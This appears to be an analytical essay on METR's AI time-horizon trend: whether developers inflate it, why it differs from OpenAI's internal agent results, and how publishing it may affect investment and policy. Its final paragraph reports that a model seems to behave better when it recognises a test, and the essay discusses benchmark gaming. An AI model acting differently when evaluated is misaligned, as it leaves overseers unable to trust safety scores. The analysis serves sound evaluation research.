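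The remaining objection concerns impossible tasks, and it matters most for an 80% horizon. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, or give up on an idea while the agent is still working on it. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but a company's records will contain them. If 15% of the tasks that staff delegate are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With a typical slope for METR's curve (the *β* of 0.86 from the o3 example), the impossible tasks reduce the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length but shorten the 50% horizon by only a third. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon above zero.

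### Do ordinary causes explain the gap?

The gap is also large at 50% success, where impossible tasks have less effect. An agent that succeeds at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On METR's trend line, the horizon for mid-October is about 37 hours, about 16 times longer.

Newcomers' lack of context could account for nearly all of this. METR says its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because they come from people who are new to a project. On METR's own software, its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. If that ratio applies here, 37 hours of a newcomer's time corresponds to between 2 and 7.5 hours of an insider's. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of its own researchers would take, then a two-hour horizon at OpenAI and METR's 37 hours could describe the same ability, measured in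 an insider's time at OpenAI and a newcomer's at METR.

Messiness could also explain the whole gap. On METR's curve, an agent with a 37-hour horizon should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks, 44 percentage points more than OpenAI's agents managed. Kwa and colleagues measured a drop of about eight points per messy feature, so five or six more features would account for the difference. METR's average task has about three messy features and a research paper has at least nine, and everyday research tasks probably fall somewhere in between. This estimate extrapolates beyond most of METR's data, so it shows only that the effect could be large enough.

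Training that favours verifiable work could also produce a gap like this, even if nobody aimed at METR's number. METR expects time horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and a factor of 16 is only slightly more than one order of magnitude.

Each of these causes could explain most of the gap, so its size is very weak evidence about whether developers have inflated the horizon. An error in measuring human time is a less likely explanation, because even a large systematic error moved horizons by a factor of only 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. Missing context would shorten real-world horizons by a roughly constant factor, so they should grow at the same rate as METR's. If developers were training models to do well on tasks like METR's without making them better at real work, METR's horizons should grow faster than real-world ones.

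### Is the gap growing?

OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of growth. Raising the success rate on tasks of a given length from 23% to 46% multiplies the odds of success by 2.9. With the same slope of 0.86, the 50% horizon becomes 3.4 times as long, which means it doubled every four months from March to October, close to METR's 3.6. The slope in OpenAI's data is probably flatter, since the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes and the 50% horizon is over two hours. With a slope that fits both figures, the horizon would have grown nearly sixfold, doubling every 2.7 months.

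A given gain in the success rate lengthens the horizon more when the slope is flatter, so the faster figure deserves less trust. Researchers' choice of tasks could also have distorted the result in either direction. But the estimate provides no evidence that METR's horizons have been growing faster than the agents' ability at OpenAI's own work.

Naam's evidence suggests otherwise, but it covers only four months and one success rate, 80%. A small rise in the share of impossible tasks would hide the growth. If that share went from 10% to 15% between June and October, the 80% horizon would be less than half as long as it would otherwise have been, cancelling about four months of progress. Researchers may well have caused such a rise by trusting agents with more ambitious work. More reports from OpenAI over the next year, ideally with a fixed set of tasks, would help show whether reliability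 has really stalled.

The other signs of inflation are mostly absent or impossible to read:

- **50% against 80% horizons.** At OpenAI the 50% horizon appears to have grown quickly and the 80% horizon slowly, which is what training on a few benchmark tasks would produce. But nobody can practise for the jobs that researchers will think of next month. If this pattern appears in ordinary work, it is weak evidence of gaming when it appears on METR's chart.
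- **Old against new tasks.** The doubling time that METR estimated from TH1.1 and TH2 together, 3.6 months, lies between its two TH1.1 estimates for recent models, 2.9 and 4.3 months. The trend didn't break when METR added tasks that no model had seen. A separate trend for TH2 would be a better test, though with so few baselines it would depend on METR's own estimates of task length.
- **Public against private tasks.** The 40% drop in Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is still the main warning sign, and it came mostly from four tasks.
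- **Verifiable tasks against judgment.** Models are clearly better at verifiable tasks. They are also improving at designing evaluations, so their judgment isn't standing still, but the ratings are too coarse to show whether it is falling further behind.

The last comparison, between test scores and the amount of work people get done, is difficult because people have changed how they work. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR came to distrust the data from the follow-up to its early-2025 experiment with programmers. METR lost people who refused to work without AI, and it had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so it was no longer clear how much time they had spent on any one task.

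METR's pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, published on 30 November, avoids most of these problems. METR counted only the hours people were actively working. It also gave everyone the same task and assigned the models at random, so participants' choices of task and tool could not affect the result.

The 1.8-fold speed-up in the pilot is evidence that newer models save people time, and it would be hard to explain if all the progress on METR's chart came from gaming. But the pilot can't show whether the horizon has grown faster than people's productivity, because nobody knows how much time a doubling of the horizon should save. Someone whose AI can do tasks twice as long may still spend most of the day deciding what to try and checking the results.

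OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August its agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Some teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw fewer people come, and one team stopped holding them. But high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI said that overall research progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of activity. As agents take over more of the work, the tasks they do badly take up more of the researchers' time and limit how fast the rest can go.

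## Can a published trend change the progress it predicts?

METR's chart could change how fast AI improves even if every measurement on it is accurate. An investor who believes the trend may pay for a bigger data centre, and a senator who believes it may try to stop one. Neither action inflates a model's score, so keeping test tasks private and checking for cheating would not prevent this effect. People on both sides of the argument about AI cite the chart, but there is much less evidence that it has changed investment or legislation.

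### Moore's law and the Keeling Curve

In his New York Times article, Kevin Roose compared METR's chart to Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years.

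Moore's forecast gradually became a plan. A new generation of chips needs new machines, chemicals and design software from many companies, and each has to invest years ahead without knowing whether the others will be ready. From the 1990s the industry published joint roadmaps that listed what each part of the supply chain had to achieve and by when. In 2000 Moore called his law "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who wrote one of METR's tasks, quotes him and argues that Moore's law is a prescription. That is fair for its later years, but in 1965 the law was a line through a handful of points and nobody was using it as a target.

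The other comparison is with the Keeling Curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that Charles David Keeling began at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, in 1958. The concentration has since risen from about 315 parts per million to more than 425. Steinhardt (2026), in *Building technology to drive AI governance*, calls global monitoring of carbon dioxide and temperature a foundation of modern climate policy, and offers METR's horizons as a measurement that could similarly guide strategy on AI. Most people who cite the Keeling Curve want it to bend down, and it hasn't, although emissions might have grown faster if nobody had published it.

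| | Moore's law | Keeling Curve | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures | The chip industry | Scientists with no stake in emissions | A non-profit that sells no AI but needs developers' cooperation |
| What they measure | Components on a chip | Carbon dioxide in the air | A statistical estimate based on a task suite |
| Who gains when it rises | Chip makers and their customers | Nobody directly | AI developers and their investors |
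| Use in planning engineering | High | None | Low |
| What readers want | Growth that keeps up | A fall | They disagree |

Like the trend described by Moore's law, the time horizon has grown exponentially through the work of competing firms. But a chip maker can turn a target for the number of components on a chip into specifications for its suppliers, whereas an AI developer can't work out what to build from a target horizon of 200 hours. The trend could still coordinate spending on things everyone knows they will need, such as data centres.

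Like the Keeling Curve of atmospheric carbon dioxide, the time horizon is measured by outsiders who worry about what they are measuring. But measurement changes behaviour fastest when it identifies who is responsible. In Steinhardt's example, once satellites could trace methane leaks to particular oil and gas sites, operators began to repair major leaks within days. The Keeling Curve doesn't identify individual emitters. METR's chart does identify each model, but a company gains publicity from a high point on it.

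Nguyen and Fithian point out that, unlike either precedent, METR's chart plots an estimate that statisticians can criticise and improve. Readers may react to a change in the method, such as the new task suite that lengthened GPT-5's estimated horizon, as if AI itself had changed.

### Forecasts that affect their own accuracy

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and three colleagues gave the name "performative prediction" to forecasts that change the outcome they predict. For example, a navigation app that predicts a quiet road may send so many drivers there that the road jams.

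A simple model shows what this could do to a trend. Suppose horizons would grow at a rate of *a* doublings a year if nobody published a forecast. Once someone publishes a forecast of *g* doublings a year, people respond, and the actual rate becomes

r = a + εg

Here *ε* is the strength of the response. It is positive if the forecast mostly attracts investment and negative if it mostly provokes restrictions. METR then measures the new rate, publishes it, and people respond again. If *ε* is between −1 and 1, the forecast and the actual rate settle at the same value, a / (1 − ε). Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, meaning it is the best forecast for the world its publication produces.

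A doubling time of seven months settles at 6.3 months if *ε* = 0.1 and at 7.7 months if *ε* = −0.1. Publication alone could have shortened the doubling time from METR's original 6.8 months to the 3.6 months of November 2026 only if *ε* were about 0.47. Nearly half of all current growth would then be a response to the forecast, which is very hard to believe because growth had already sped up before METR published the chart.

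In this model, a forecast that has settled is correct, so its accuracy doesn't show whether publishing it had an effect. If METR's trend instead served as a warning and persuaded governments to slow AI development, the extrapolation would turn out wrong because people had used it as METR hoped.

### Investors who treat the trend as a schedule

In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia published *2026*, an essay for company founders and the clearest example of an investor using METR's trend to plan. It describes the performance of long-running agents as the one exponential curve to bet on, and cites METR for a doubling time of about seven months. Sequoia extends the trend and concludes that agents should reliably complete a full day of expert work by 2028, a year of it by 2034 and a century of it by 2037. The firm tells founders that the ambitious version of their roadmap is now the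 realistic one.

Sequoia, a leading investor, used the trend to advise companies on what to build, but this doesn't show that it invested in anything because of the trend. The essay gives a different trigger for its optimism, the progress of Claude Code and similar tools in the preceding weeks. Sequoia also makes money from AI companies, so it had reason to be optimistic anyway. The founders it addresses mostly build products on other companies' models, so persuading them would increase demand for AI sooner than it would improve the models.

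*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* argues that the chart has probably increased venture funding, since venture capitalists tend to copy one another. It also cites an article in The Atlantic that used the chart as evidence against an AI bubble. Roose wrote that companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the chart's line going up, and that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market. But neither piece names a purchase, loan or share issue that depended on the chart, and developers had strong reasons to buy computing power without it. Roose's other comparison is to the analyst Mary Meeker, who moved markets during the internet boom with slides showing the growth of online business. It may describe the chart's effect on investors better, because her slides could raise share prices whether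 or not they changed how fast the internet grew.

AI progress has been much faster than METR's earlier trend line. On METR's November 2026 trend line, the 80% horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the first half of 2029 or soon after, about five years before Sequoia's date. If AI developers were using the earlier line as chip makers used Moore's, they would try to keep up with it, and growth would tend to stay near the published rate. A target can set a minimum pace, but it doesn't explain why companies would be years ahead of it.

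A reader who replied to *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* objected that METR published the chart on 19 March 2025, too late to influence Claude 3.7 Sonnet or any earlier model. This is true, but it doesn't apply to later models. The reader also argued that AI progress, unlike Moore's law, doesn't depend on anyone's will because it follows scaling laws, which relate a model's capability to the computing power and data used in training. But people decide how much computing power to buy, and scaling laws only describe what a given amount will achieve.

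Any investment prompted by the trend would affect AI progress after a delay, since a data centre often takes a year or more to build. Money invested in 2025 because of the chart would mostly affect models from 2026 onwards. Extending the latest trend assumes that investors will keep responding to it as strongly, but their response could weaken or reverse. If horizons appeared to stall, perhaps only because METR had run out of long tasks, investors might cut their spending and cause a real slowdown.

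### Campaigners and officials who want to slow AI

Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart helped spur advocacy for a slowdown before the idea became front-page news in the United States in summer 2026. They name the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

On 25 February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that, according to METR, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months (Congressional Record, 2026). At the end of the speech he said he would soon introduce legislation to ban new AI data centres. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez did so on 25 March (Daly, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction*). His office said the bill would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up" (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

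But Sanders had already called for a nationwide pause on new data centres in a December 2025 video, as Newser reported in *Sanders Calls for a Halt to AI Data Center Construction* (2025). In his February speech, the METR figure gets one sentence among long passages on jobs, children's mental health, electricity and the wealth of AI's backers. He may have seen the chart before December, but the record shows only that he used it to support a proposal he had already made. Nguyen and Fithian cite no particular decision that the chart changed in Bengio's case. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which draws on the chart, so the chart has at least reached the officials who read that report.

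The best-documented effects of publishing the trend are on people who work on AI safety, including METR, which used it to assess OpenAI's next models. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore*, written by someone who has spent a good deal of time on capability tests, says the horizon helps in planning research for the coming months and years. Such assessments and plans affect what safeguards exist, but probably have little influence on how quickly horizons grow.

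A law like the one Sanders proposed would have a much larger effect. Suppose it stopped all growth in computing power, and that horizons grow in step with the combined gains from hardware and better methods. If each contributes half of the progress, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about seven. If AI tools have tripled the speed at which researchers find better methods, as in Cotra's calculation, hardware contributes a quarter of the progress, and the doubling time would rise to 4.8 months. Horizon growth would slow further in both cases because researchers need computing power for their experiments. In practice a US ban would act slowly, since existing data centres would keep running and companies could build abroad.

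Forecasters usually handle this possibility by assuming that nobody intervenes. Lifland and his colleagues attached that condition to their 2027 forecast. The condition makes the forecast easier to interpret, but harder to test if somebody does intervene.

### One world and no comparison

Measuring how much the chart has changed AI progress would require knowing what would have happened if METR had kept its results private. Comparing growth before and after March 2025 doesn't isolate the chart's effect, because reinforcement learning, computing power and AI's own contribution to research were all changing too. A large effect is unlikely because the doubling time has stayed close to its 2024 level. But growth might have slowed without the chart, or the chart may have prompted extra investment and extra caution that cancelled each other out.

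Researchers could more easily test a narrower question: whether the share prices of chip makers or AI companies move in the hours after METR posts a surprising result. METR often publishes well after a model's release, so the effect of its announcement can be separated from that of the launch. A clear reaction would show that investors trade on the chart, but not that developers build faster because of it. Evidence of an effect on developers would have to come from companies' plans and budgets. The chip industry's published roadmaps provide such evidence for that industry, but nothing similar has appeared for time horizons.

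### Why METR publishes anyway

METR's leaders think the public and governments know too little about AI's progress. Roose reported that its researchers aren't rooting for any outcome and want to find out what is happening in time for people to make good decisions. In *The most important graph in AI right now*, a February 2025 interview, co-founder Beth Barnes said that "the experts are not on top of this" and that people were wrong to assume experts would warn them if the situation became alarming.

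METR's founders had considered the downside of publishing long before the chart existed. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023), written when METR was still called ARC Evals, argues that sharing information about what AI agents can do significantly reduces risk, even though it may increase investment in AI. In the discussion of the post, Christiano gave two reasons for accepting this downside and thought either was enough. The first was that understanding AI's capabilities is valuable in itself, and the second was that some improvements to agents might be good for safety, because agents that work through steps people can follow are easier to oversee.

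The second reason is weaker now than when it was given. A critic in the same discussion predicted that developers would instead train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which makes their behaviour harder to check, and reinforcement learning has since become central to how developers build agents. The first reason depends on who uses the information, not on how agents work. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* mainly objects that AI companies and investors can act on the chart immediately, while the general public learns little from it beyond what people learn from using AI themselves. On this view, publication speeds up the race and shifts power towards the industry. The writer concedes that governments also seem to learn from the chart, but is unsure whether they draw good conclusions.

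Another commenter on Christiano's post thought the main question was what people would have done anyway. The answer favours METR in the case of developers, who already had their own tests and commercial reasons to want models that could do longer tasks. It is less clear for investors, who may have had no other simple measure of progress from outside the industry. The same question applies to the benefits of publishing, since Sanders wanted to pause data centres before he cited METR in the Senate.

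*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* suggests that evaluators put more effort into measurements that imply how AI should develop, such as how easily people can monitor a model. Steinhardt makes a similar case for public scores on deception and sycophancy (flattering users), comparing them to the fuel-efficiency ratings that car makers advertise. If companies competed on such scores, they would have a reason to make safer models, but also a reason to game the scores. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 seems to, could score well without being safer in ordinary use.
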